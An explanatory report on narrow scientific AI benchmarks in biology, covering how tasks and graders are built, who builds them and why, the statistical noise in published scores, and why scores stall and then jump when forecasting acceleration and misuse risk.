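# Reading plateaus and jumps in narrow scientific AI benchmarks when forecasting risk

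## What do narrow scientific benchmarks test, and what are they asked to predict?

A narrow scientific benchmark is a fixed set of graded tasks confined to one laboratory technique or one scientific field. Researchers give the tasks to an AI system and publish the share it answers correctly as its score. Most of these benchmarks come from biology, and many have appeared since late 2025. Forecasters look to the scores for signs that AI will speed up scientific research or make biology easier to misuse.

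Biology suits this kind of test because an AI system can do some biological research tasks entirely on a computer, and a program can check the results. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for research, points out that scientists can separate bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, from physical experiments.

### Assays, agents and pass rates

An assay is a laboratory measurement technique that produces a particular kind of data. Single-cell RNA sequencing, for example, measures the RNA in individual cells to show which genes are active. Spatial transcriptomics adds the position of the RNA within the tissue. *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* (Workman, 2026) describes one spatial method in which a thin section of tissue lies on a slide covered with small beads, and DNA attached to the beads captures the RNA above them. The output is a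 large table of numbers and a detailed image, and a single spatial experiment can produce 7 terabytes of data.

Turning that table into a finding takes several steps. An analyst discards poor measurements (quality control), puts the rest on a common scale (normalization) and compresses thousands of gene readings into a few dimensions (dimensionality reduction). The analyst also groups similar cells (clustering) and names the groups (cell typing). They can then compare gene activity between groups (differential expression) or look at which cells are near each other.

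An agent is a language model that works in steps, running code and using tools until it submits an answer. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, tools, control loop and computer environment. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for single-cell data, uses a simple open-source harness called mini-SWE-agent. The harness extracts the first block of code from the model's response, runs it and returns the output or error message, and then the model responds again. The loop runs for at most 100 rounds, and the default time limit is ten minutes.

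A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A grader, usually a short program, then compares the submitted answer with a stored one and returns pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. In scBench, each model attempts each task three times, so each task scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the overall score is the average across tasks. A run that ends without an answer counts as a failure, so the score reflects an agent's ability to finish and format its work as well as its skill in biology.

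### SpatialBench as a model case

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) contains 146 tasks in spatial transcriptomics. The researchers work at LatchBio, a company that sells data-analysis software and AI agents to biologists. The tasks cover five measurement technologies (MERFISH, Seeker, Visium, Xenium and AtlasXomics) and seven categories, the analysis steps described above. The best model in the plain harness passed 38% of its runs.

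The benchmark's tasks come from real analyses supplied by scientists and by makers of the measurement technology, with each workflow split into steps. Each step includes the data as they stood immediately before it, a prompt describing the scientific goal, and a grader. Workman explains that the workflows were split because models failed so often at whole analyses that grading the final conclusion gave little information, while grading single steps could show where an agent succeeded.

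One published sample task uses human bone measured with Visium, which reads gene activity at many small spots across a tissue section. The agent receives a file that already contains the gene readings and an estimate of the mix of cell types at each spot. Its instructions are to group the spots into niches, find the niche where new bone is forming, and return the ten genes most enriched there. A competent agent clusters the spots by their mix of cells and picks out the cluster rich in bone-forming cells. It then compares gene activity in that cluster with activity in the rest of the section and submits ten gene names.

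The grader for this task checks the names against a reference list. Workman and colleagues print example settings for such a grader with six reference genes, all associated with bone: COL1A1, COL1A2, SPP1, SPARC, BGLAP and IBSP. The settings use recall, the share of the reference list that the agent found:

recall = (reference genes in the answer) ÷ (all reference genes)

The threshold is 0.5, so an answer containing any three of the six passes. The agent is not penalized for the other seven genes. The benchmark often relaxes the penalty for extra genes because an analysis may turn up a valid gene that the reference list lacks.

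Other tasks need different grading programs. For a cell count, the program accepts any number within a set distance of the stored value. For a set of cell types, it can compute the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels shared by the submitted and stored sets divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If the stored answer is A, B and C and the agent submits A, B and D, the similarity is 2/4, which passes if the threshold is 0.5. None of these programs checks the agent's reasoning, so an analysis passes or fails on its final answer alone, however careful or careless it was.

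### What makes a task good

Workman and colleagues set three conditions for a task. The simplest, verifiability, is that a program must be able to check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion. They left out problems they could not grade robustly without subjective judgment.

Scientific durability is harder to achieve, because competent analysts can choose different algorithms or cutoffs, and a good task's answer should hold for any of those choices. Workman and colleagues state the rule for scBench as "specify what, not how". They set a tolerance by running the analysis with several valid methods and accepting the range of results. In one scBench task, the agent must report how many clusters a set of blood cells forms. The stored answer is 12, and anything from 10 to 14 passes. The tolerance can be tighter when the prompt names the method.

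Finally, the answer must depend on the data supplied. SpatialBench's developers remove stored results that an agent could read off, and they test tasks on agents told to guess from prior knowledge. This matters in the bone task because a biologist could name several of the six reference genes from memory. Another published SpatialBench sample fails the condition. The agent must rescale each gene in a brain dataset so that its average is zero, then report the average for one gene. The answer is always zero, so an agent that knows this can pass without opening the file.

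Meeting all of these conditions at once was difficult. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports that the benchmark by then had 159 tasks, and that independent experts' attempts left a verified subset of 115.

scBench applies the same design to 394 tasks from six single-cell platforms. Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, in *EpiBench*, extend it with 106 tasks in epigenomics, the study of chemical marks and DNA packaging that affect gene activity.

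### Short tasks, long tasks and knowledge tests

All three benchmarks consist of short-horizon tasks, in which the agent carries out one analysis step. A long-horizon task covers every step from raw data to a scientific conclusion, and takes far more time and money. Claude Opus 4.5, the top model in the original SpatialBench results, took about two minutes and 14 cents per task. In *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), where agents rebuild the analyses of published studies from an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data, a typical attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

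Longer tasks also test a different skill. An error in quality control can spoil every later step, and a good analyst goes back to fix it. Workman and colleagues acknowledge that testing single frozen steps does not fully capture this. To address it, LatchBio built SpatialBench-Long, a set of 24 tasks. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks as recovering biological claims from raw or near-raw data with no prescribed method. In one task, the agent compares a tumor with samples from places the cancer has spread to, and must find the part of the tumor it spread from. Workman reports that building each task took three people roughly a week.

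Durability becomes a bigger problem over a long chain, because every step adds defensible alternatives. Benchmark builders have handled this differently, and their choices determine what a score means. In *GeneBench-Pro*, an OpenAI benchmark of 129 problems in genetics and related fields, Li and Ho (2026) argue that tasks built on real datasets often lack a demonstrably unique answer. They simulate their data so that they know the process that generated it and can check that plausible mistakes lead to clearly wrong results. The drawback is that the designers invented the complications the agent has to sort out. Koch uses real data but specifies the analyses and general methods in advance, which tests whether an agent can execute a plan but not whether it can devise one.

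Scores also mean different things on different benchmarks. A pass on GeneBench-Pro requires the correct final answer. BixBench3 gives an agent credit for each output that matches the published study, so a score of 0.48 means that the agent reproduced about half of the requested outputs on average, not that it completed half of the studies.

Knowledge tests are older and simpler. The system answers questions, often multiple-choice, from what it learned in training. SpatialBench also contains 45 multiple-choice tasks, but the correct option depends on a dataset. One prompt offers four descriptions of how a group of cells changes after a kidney injury, and the agent has to track those cells across the time points to choose. Some benchmarks are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* places LAB-Bench, an earlier set of biology tasks, among the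 knowledge tests of the "chatbot" era. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026), written for the company that now develops LAB-Bench's successor, calls LAB-Bench the first agentic benchmark for research tasks.

### Who builds them, and what they stand to gain

LatchBio is the most prolific builder of these benchmarks. Its November 2026 releases alone include benchmarks on neuroscience, antibody development, proteomics and rare disease. The company sells agents to scientists and analysis software that makers of laboratory kits can offer under their own brands. Workman, one of its founders, says LatchBio tries to get AI laboratories to compete on its benchmarks because better models improve its products. The company intends the tasks for training as well as testing, according to its *SpatialBench* announcement. Through Latch Biosecurity, it also sells AI developers audits of how far their models raise the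 risk of biological misuse.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit funded primarily by former Google head Eric Schmidt, built LAB-Bench and BixBench, the predecessor of BixBench3. In November 2025 it created a for-profit company, Edison Scientific, to sell its AI research tools. Rodriques and White (2025), in *Announcing Edison Scientific*, said they would run both organizations for the time being, with controls on conflicts of interest. The connection matters when reading results because Edison's *Introducing Edison Analysis* promotes a company product by reporting that it beat two rival agents on BixBench, and Koch writes that the BixBench3 results feed directly into work on Kosmos, Edison's AI scientist.

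OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models that the benchmarks rank. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) concludes that its own GPT models are among the strongest at scientific reasoning under uncertainty. Because OpenAI used GPT models to find and harden weak problems during development, it suspected that the benchmark might be biased against them. It gave 50 of the problems to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, which allows some outside checking. OpenAI also has a product to promote in this market. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the company had released a model aimed at research and drug discovery.

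Anthropic has its own bioinformatics benchmark, BioMysteryBench, and, according to Workman, includes LatchBio's benchmarks in the documents that accompany its models. Its stake in biology is growing. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, cites a press report that Anthropic bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio in a $400 million deal.

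These interests can favor either high or low scores. A model developer benefits when its own model scores well. A company that sells specialized tools or new benchmarks can benefit when general-purpose models score badly, because the low scores give customers a reason to buy its products.

### The two events forecasters want to date

AI speeds up science if discoveries, or the treatments that follow from them, arrive sooner than they would have without it. OpenAI writes that if agents reliably automated this kind of analysis, they "could significantly accelerate scientific discovery". But analysis is only one stage of research. A benchmark run begins after someone has collected the data and ends when the agent submits its answer. NTI describes the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint. Drug development also requires years of clinical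 trials, and Axios noted in April 2026 that no drug designed entirely by AI had completed the final phase.

AI would make misuse easier if it let someone cause biological harm who could not have done so before, or do so with less skill, time or money. Uplift is how much AI improves what a person can do. Measuring it requires testing people with and without AI, and a benchmark run involves no people. SpatialBench's subject matter is also remote from weapons, since its data come from kidney, ovary, bone, brain and liver tissue. Forecasters still pay attention to a rising score because it could be a sign of general skill that carries over to dangerous work.

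Some benchmarks relate more directly to risk because they test dual-use biology, meaning knowledge and skills that serve both medicine and weapons. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found recent gains concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Whether success at those tasks would help someone cause harm has to be tested separately.

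## How have scores moved since 2025, and how much of the movement is noise?

Scores on narrow biology benchmarks have mostly risen since late 2025, with several stalls and at least one apparent fall. Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, because even the larger benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks and some have about twenty. Benchmark builders have also revised the tasks repeatedly, so some of the largest rises are between scores on two different tests.

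### The published record

Most of the scores come from LatchBio and Anthropic. LatchBio runs new models on its own benchmarks, and Anthropic reports some of the same benchmarks in the system cards that accompany its new models. LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* gives results from May 2026, and its *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* gives results from August. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

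In the table, Opus and Mythos are Anthropic model lines, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and "Sol" means GPT-5.6 Sol. A version break is a change in tasks, graders or harness after which scores can't be directly compared with earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Tester and harness | Tasks | Score | Version break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench | Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Workman and colleagues, plain harness | 146 | 38% | Earlier release had 98 tasks |
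| SpatialBench | May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | LatchBio | 159 | 57.4% | 146 to 159 tasks |
| SpatialBench | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | LatchBio | 159 | 57.6% | |
| SpatialBench | May 2026 | Opus 4.6 | LatchBio | 159 | 52.8% | |
| SpatialBench | May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | LatchBio | 159 | 52.4% | |
| SpatialBench Verified | July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, shell and file editor | 115 | 66.6% | 159 to 115 tasks, new tester |
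| SpatialBench Verified | July 2026 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, same | 115 | 69.2% | |
| SpatialBench Verified | July 2026 | Opus 5 | Anthropic, same | 115 | 72.5% | |
| SpatialBench Verified | Sept 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, restricted software installs | 115 | 77.6% | Harness settings |
| scBench | July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, shell and file editor | 195 | 58.2% | 394 tasks at launch, revised in May |
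| scBench | July 2026 | Opus 5 | Anthropic, same | 195 | 60.6% | |
| scBench | Aug 2026 | Opus 5 | LatchBio, Claude Code or Pi | about 195 | 60.1% | New tester and harness |
| scBench | Aug 2026 | Sol | LatchBio | about 195 | 62.1% | |
| scBench | Sept 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, restricted software installs | 195 | 61.9% | New tester and harness |
| SpatialBench-Long | May 2026 | Best agents | Diks and colleagues | 24 | 11.1% | |
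| SpatialBench-Long | Aug 2026 | Opus 4.8 | LatchBio | 24 | 11.1% | |
| SpatialBench-Long | Aug 2026 | Opus 5 | LatchBio, Claude Code or Pi | 24 | 25.0% | |
| SpatialBench-Long | Aug 2026 | Sol | LatchBio | 24 | 38.9% | |
| scBench-Long | Aug 2026 | Opus 5 | LatchBio, Claude Code or Pi | 21 | 3.2 points above Sol | |
| EpiBench | Aug 2026 | Opus 5 | LatchBio, Claude Code or Pi | 106 | 4.2 points below Opus 4.8 | |
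| GeneBench-Pro | 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 129 | 12.0% | |
| GeneBench-Pro | 2026 | Sol | OpenAI | 129 | 28.7% | |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, shell and file editor | see below | 42.4% | Six problems removed |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | July 2026 | Opus 5 | Anthropic, same | same | 49.4% | |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set | Sept 2026 | Opus 5 | Anthropic, restricted installs and web access | same | 51.8% | Harness settings |
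| BioMysteryBench, hard set | Sept 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, same | same | 44.1% | |

The clearest stall came in May 2026, when LatchBio tested two new models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, on SpatialBench. The models attempted the 159 tasks three times, for 477 runs each. The published percentages work out to 275 passes for GPT-5.5, compared with 274 for GPT-5.4, and 250 for Opus 4.7, compared with 252 for Opus 4.6.

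The totals stayed flat even though results on particular kinds of data changed. Across the five measurement technologies, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 11.1 points on Xenium tasks, tied on one other technology and trailed on three. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on three technologies and worse on two. One task where it did worse asks the agent to report how strongly the activity of two genes rises and falls together. Both genes help build myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers. GPT-5.4 passed two of its three runs, while GPT-5.5 failed all three because it rescaled the data in a way that turned a positive relationship negative.

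Two months later the top published score was 72.5%, 15 points higher. But by then Anthropic was using the verified subset of 115 tasks, and the filtering alone raised scores by 11.6 points in LatchBio's results. The remaining few points are a difference between models from different companies, run by different testers.

Mythos 5.1 then scored 77.6% on the same 115 tasks under stricter conditions. For the first time, Anthropic limited which software packages an agent could install during a run. The September card lists exactly the same scores for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as the July card, so Anthropic probably tested only the new model under the new rule. If the restriction hurt performance, the published gap understates the improvement.

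The 77.6% is hard to check independently. Mythos 5.1 is open only to vetted users, and the generally available version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on SpatialBench Verified, the model refused 16.8% of runs in one harness and 49.3% in another. Counting refusals as failures caps its score in the second harness at 50.7%. Dropping the refused runs does not solve the problem, because the refusals were concentrated in certain kinds of task and the remaining tasks differ in difficulty. Fable 5.1 also refused every long-horizon task.

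Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a protein-design test but no score for SpatialBench or scBench. LatchBio has moved on to new collections. On December 1 it released BioBench-Hard, 80 of the most difficult tasks from across its benchmarks, in "newly-improved" form. Because LatchBio selected the tasks for difficulty and edited them, scores on BioBench-Hard cannot extend any series in the table.

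scBench has a similar gap in its history. It launched with 394 tasks, and the system cards use a version with 195, which Anthropic calls SingleCellBench. In between, LatchBio's *scBench Updates* announced that scientists had reviewed and revised the tasks. The same update reported that Gemini 3.1, a Google model, had doubled the accuracy of its predecessor, that Opus 4.7 had improved modestly and that GPT-5.5 had shown no significant improvement. A revision and a new set of models that arrive together are hard to separate unless the tester also reruns the old models on the revised tasks.

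The later scBench scores are more reassuring. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 60.6% in July, and LatchBio measured it at 60.1% in August with different harnesses. LatchBio's analysis covers 574 runs, or nearly three for each of 195 tasks.

On the long-horizon benchmarks, a few runs can move a score by several points. The SpatialBench-Long scores are consistent with three runs on each of 24 tasks. Out of those 72 runs, 11.1% would be 8 passes, 25.0% would be 18, and 38.9% would be 28. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes scBench-Long, which has 21 tasks. If each task was also run three times, Opus 5's 3.2-point lead over Sol would be two more passes out of 63 runs.

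Time limits also affect these scores, because some runs end without an answer. When LatchBio excluded those runs, Opus 5's score on SpatialBench-Long rose only from 25.0% to 27.8%, still about 11 points behind Sol.

### The interval around a single score

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the many tasks its designers could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, even with the same model. The usual 95% interval estimates the size of this effect:

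p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Opus 5 scored 72.5% on the 115 tasks in SpatialBench Verified. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks, which comes to 0.042. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, from 64% to 81%. Mythos 5.1's score of 77.6% falls inside that interval.

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving its width takes four times as many tasks. LatchBio would need about 850 tasks of the same kind to measure a score near 72.5% to within 3 points.

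If the question is only which model did better on these 115 tasks, only the variation between runs matters. Forecasters treat the score as a sign of skill at spatial analysis in general, so the choice of tasks is also a source of error for them. The interval may even be too narrow for their purpose, because the formula assumes a random sample and LatchBio kept only tasks that a program could grade. Adding more tasks chosen the same way would not remove any bias this caused.

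Anthropic's two system cards give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs of the same model. The company tested three models on BioMysteryBench in July and retested them in September, after restricting access to software and websites. On the hard set, which contains problems that human experts failed to solve, Opus 5 rose from 49.4% to 51.8% and Mythos 5 fell from 46.5% to 44.7%. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, rose from 34.1% to 39.4%. Anthropic describes the September scores as "within the noise of previously reported scores".

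That explanation is plausible because the hard set is tiny. All the hard-set scores in the two cards are multiples of 1/170, as they would be with 17 problems run ten times each. Sonnet 5's rise of 5.3 points would then be nine extra passes in 170 runs. Chance could easily produce a difference that large between two sets of runs, although the new settings may also have contributed. The same caution applies to Mythos 5.1's September score of 44.1%, which is below Opus 5's scores in both months.

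### Why three runs are not three pieces of evidence

Each agent attempts each of EpiBench's 106 tasks three times, and treating the resulting 318 runs as separate observations makes the interval too narrow. One system passed 143 of its 318 runs, or 45.0%. With n set to 318, the formula gives about 5.5 points either way, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues report an interval of 36.3% to 53.7%, or 8.7 points either way.

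The difference arises because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. In an extreme case from SpatialBench, the agent has to report the share of genes whose readings differ between male and female donors in a sample of nerve tissue. The correct figure is about 1.2%, because the sample has only eight donors. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 treated about 10,000 measurement spots as if they were independent people, and both reported 93.876% in all six of their runs. After the first wrong answer, the other five added almost no information.

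A standard formula describes the loss. If each task has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the variance of the score is larger than it would be with independent runs by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor is 1 when the runs are independent (ρ = 0) and m when every repeat gives the same result (ρ = 1), in which case the repeats add no information. The reported EpiBench interval is about 1.6 times as wide as the naive one, so the variance is about 2.5 times as large. With three runs per task, ρ is therefore about three quarters, and the 318 runs carry roughly as much information as 126 independent ones.

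Extra runs would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark contains. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of runs on EpiBench's 106 tasks would narrow it only from 8.7 points to about 8.3. New tasks would help far more. The sound way to calculate the interval is to average each task's runs first and then measure how much those averages vary between tasks, as Workman and colleagues do for SpatialBench.

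### Comparing two models task by task

One model can be better than another even when the intervals around their scores overlap. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the difficulty of the tasks, which are the same for both models. An unusually hard set lowers both scores but may barely change the gap between them.

A paired comparison takes advantage of this. For each task, the analyst subtracts the old model's score from the new model's score. The average of these differences is the change in the total, and its uncertainty depends only on how much the differences vary:

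standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √n

Tasks that both models always pass, or always fail, contribute a difference of zero. Only tasks on which the models disagree add much uncertainty.

LatchBio reports a test of Opus 5 in two harnesses, with 508 pairs of runs. The two results matched in 87% of the pairs, and each harness did better in about half of the other 66. The standard error of the difference in pass rates is therefore roughly √66 ÷ 508, or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. Two unrelated sets of 508 runs with pass rates near 60% would have given a margin of 6 points, so pairing halves the uncertainty without extra runs. Clustering would widen both margins if some of the pairs came from the same tasks.

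The calculation requires results for each task, and the system cards give only totals. LatchBio says it publishes complete data for the May comparison on its benchmark website, which would let outsiders do the calculation for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A paired comparison between benchmark versions is also possible, but only on tasks that stayed the same, with the same harness and graders.

### The best of many systems

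Headlines usually report the top score, which tends to be too high because a system comes first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. If the tester ran the winner again on new tasks, its score would probably fall.

The effect grows with the number of systems. If the systems are equally good and each one's luck is independent, the best score will on average be about 0.6 standard errors above that system's true score with two systems, 1.5 with ten and 2.1 with 38. LatchBio tested 38 combinations of model and settings on ProteomicsBench, a set of 49 tasks about proteins, and reported that the best passed 49.7% of its runs. If luck specific to each system had a standard error of 3 points, the best score among 38 equally good systems would be about 6 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when some systems are clearly better than others, because fewer have a realistic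 chance of coming first.

If a tester tries five systems in the spring and thirty in the autumn, the best score can rise without any model improving. Comparing a specific model with its predecessor avoids this problem, unless the tester chose that pair because its result was striking.

The same selection happens with parts of a benchmark. Opus 4.7's gain of 11.1 points on Xenium was the one clear improvement among five technologies. The benchmark has 159 tasks, or about 32 per technology on average. At that size, the difference between two unpaired scores has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the gain is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 became better at handling Xenium data.

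### Which movements exceed noise?

The test in the next table is deliberately strict. Its margin treats the two scores as unrelated samples and counts each task once, however many runs it had, which usually makes the margin too wide. A change larger than the margin is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise. A smaller change may be real, but the published totals are not enough to tell.

| Movement | Change in points | 95% margin | Exceeds the margin? |
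|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.2 | ±11 | No |
| SpatialBench, Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | −0.4 | ±11 | No |
| SpatialBench, Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.5 (version break) | about +20 | ±11 | Yes |
| SpatialBench Verified, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +5.9 | ±12 | No |
| SpatialBench Verified, Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 (version break) | +5.1 | ±11 | No |
| scBench, Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1 (version break) | +3.7 | ±10 | No |
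| SpatialBench-Long, best in May to Sol in August | +27.8 | ±23 | Yes |
| SpatialBench-Long, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +13.9 | ±21 | No |
| GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.5 to Sol | +16.7 | ±10 | Yes |
| BioMysteryBench hard set, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +7.0 | ±33 with 17 problems | No |
| EpiBench, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | −4.2 | about ±13 | No |

GeneBench-Pro shows the clearest jump. It compares two successive OpenAI models on the same 129 problems, and the change is well outside the margin of error. The size of the jump is less certain. If GPT-5.5 was among the models OpenAI used to harden the problems, its score may understate its ability, and part of Sol's lead would then come from how OpenAI chose them.

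The rise on SpatialBench-Long also exceeds the margin, but only slightly. With 24 tasks and a starting score near zero, the simple formula is unreliable. A method better suited to small samples puts the true gain between about 3 and 49 points. Both scores are also inflated because each is the best of several systems, and this bias cancels only if LatchBio tried similar numbers of systems in May and August. It is reasonable to conclude that the best agents improved, but not that they became three and a half times as good.

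SpatialBench's rise from 38% in December 2025 to 57.6% in May 2026 is too large to be sampling noise, and the 13 tasks added in between cannot explain all of it. Even if GPT-5.5 had passed every run on the new tasks, it would have needed to pass about 54% of its runs on the other 146 to reach its total. This assumes that the older tasks and their graders stayed the same. A corrected grader or a better harness could have produced some of the remaining rise.

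On SpatialBench Verified, the total rise can probably be distinguished from noise, but the individual steps cannot. The score rose 11.0 points from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1, slightly less than the 11.5-point margin of error for an unpaired comparison. With one run per task, a paired comparison would place that rise outside noise unless the two models' results differed on more than about a third of the tasks. The last step, from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, would pass the same test only if the models' results differed on no more than about 8% of tasks, and Opus 5's own results differed on 13% of paired runs when only the harness changed. Averaging several runs per task would make the test more sensitive, but estimating by how much would require the results for each task.

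The May stall is just as uncertain. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed at the same 13% rate, the paired margin on 159 tasks would be between 5 and 6 points. LatchBio's results are therefore good evidence against a gain of 10 points or more, but poor evidence against a gain of 5, the size of the increase that took Mythos 5.1 to its record. A true improvement of 3 points per release could have produced both the stall and the later rise.

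scBench shows the same problem over a longer period. In the system cards, five Anthropic models scored between 56.2% and 61.9%, and each score has an interval of about 7 points either way. The figures fit a plateau, and they also fit slow, steady progress. On scBench-Long, where 3.2 points may represent two runs, the order of Opus 5 and Sol is essentially unknown.

Combining results from several benchmarks can reveal an improvement that each benchmark is too small to detect alone. In August, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on six of the seven benchmarks on which LatchBio compared them, mostly by 8 to 16 points. If the two models were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, Opus 5 would win at least six of the seven about 6% of the time, before taking the size of the gains into account. The benchmarks share methods and a builder, so they are not fully independent. Even so, the combined results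 make a general improvement more likely than any single result does. On the seventh benchmark, EpiBench, Opus 5 scored 4.2 points lower, a drop that noise could easily produce in one comparison out of seven.

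## Why do scores stall and then jump?

A benchmark score can stay flat while models improve, then rise sharply after a small further improvement. The causes include how graders turn an analysis into a pass or a fail, the mix of tasks, the timing of releases and how developers train their models. Several may contribute to the same jump.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task has ten steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If the steps are independent, the pass rate is p to the tenth power:

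| Success rate per step | Pass rate on a ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Suppose an agent passes a task only if it gets ten independent steps right. If its success rate per step rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the agent is much better, but its pass rate rises by less than 3 percentage points, which looks like a stall. The next improvement of the same size, from 0.70 to 0.90, adds 32 points.

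Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the relation around to ask how long a task an agent can finish. If the agent must succeed with probability s, the limit in steps is about:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps when its chance of getting each step right is 0.90, 14 steps when it is 0.95 and 69 when it is 0.99. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same relation to show how one trend can look flat when measured by the error rate per step, which can only shrink toward zero, and explosive when measured by task length, which keeps growing.

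The formula ignores that real agents correct some mistakes and make more mistakes after earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues tested the second effect by giving models a list of common words, each with a number attached. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in that test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not. A model whose mistakes no longer make further mistakes more likely could therefore improve on long tasks by more than the formula predicts.

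Comparing scBench with scBench-Long offers a rough check on whether errors multiply over longer tasks. Sol scored about 4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the short tasks. On the long ones, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark records, lists Sol at 42.5% and Opus 4.8 at 28.57%. This wider gap of 14 points fits the idea of multiplying errors, although with only 21 tasks it could be mostly noise. But if a long task were simply six short ones in a row, Opus 4.8 would pass only about 4% of the time. Either agents recover from many mistakes, or scBench's tasks are harder than a typical step in a long task.

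Strict graders have a similar effect on short tasks. In SpatialBench, LatchBio passes an answer only if every field is correct. One task on bone tissue has three fields: a count of measurement spots, a correlation between two genes and an interpretation. If an agent got each field right 80% of the time, independently, it would pass 51% of its runs, and at 90% it would pass 73%. The effect is weaker when the fields depend on the same intermediate result, since they tend to be right or wrong together.

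Partial credit should reveal progress earlier. Workman describes an attempt to award partial credit on long tasks by scoring checkpoints that any valid analysis must pass through. The checkpoint scores correlated only loosely with final results, so LatchBio does not yet trust them for benchmarking.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps several years before these biology benchmarks appeared. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, small models scored at chance, and scores rose well above it only once models passed a certain size. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise. If dangerous skills behaved this way, a flat score would be weak evidence that larger models will lack them.

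Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that harsh metrics had created many of the jumps. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement. One such measure, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is the probability a model assigns to each correct token, which is a word or part of a word. That probability can rise steadily while the share of completely correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up, as in the ten-step example. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real.

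Later work found evidence for both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exams, using continuous measures including the Brier score, the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answers. Performance still began to rise sharply once a model's training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. By contrast, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on four supposedly emergent tasks and found smooth S-shaped curves. A forecaster who sees only a few models can mistake the steep middle of such a curve for a sudden jump.

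A score can be hard to predict even if its rise looks smooth in hindsight. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers could predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on individual ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published results and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes a more pessimistic view that nobody can reliably predict a task score until some model has beaten chance.

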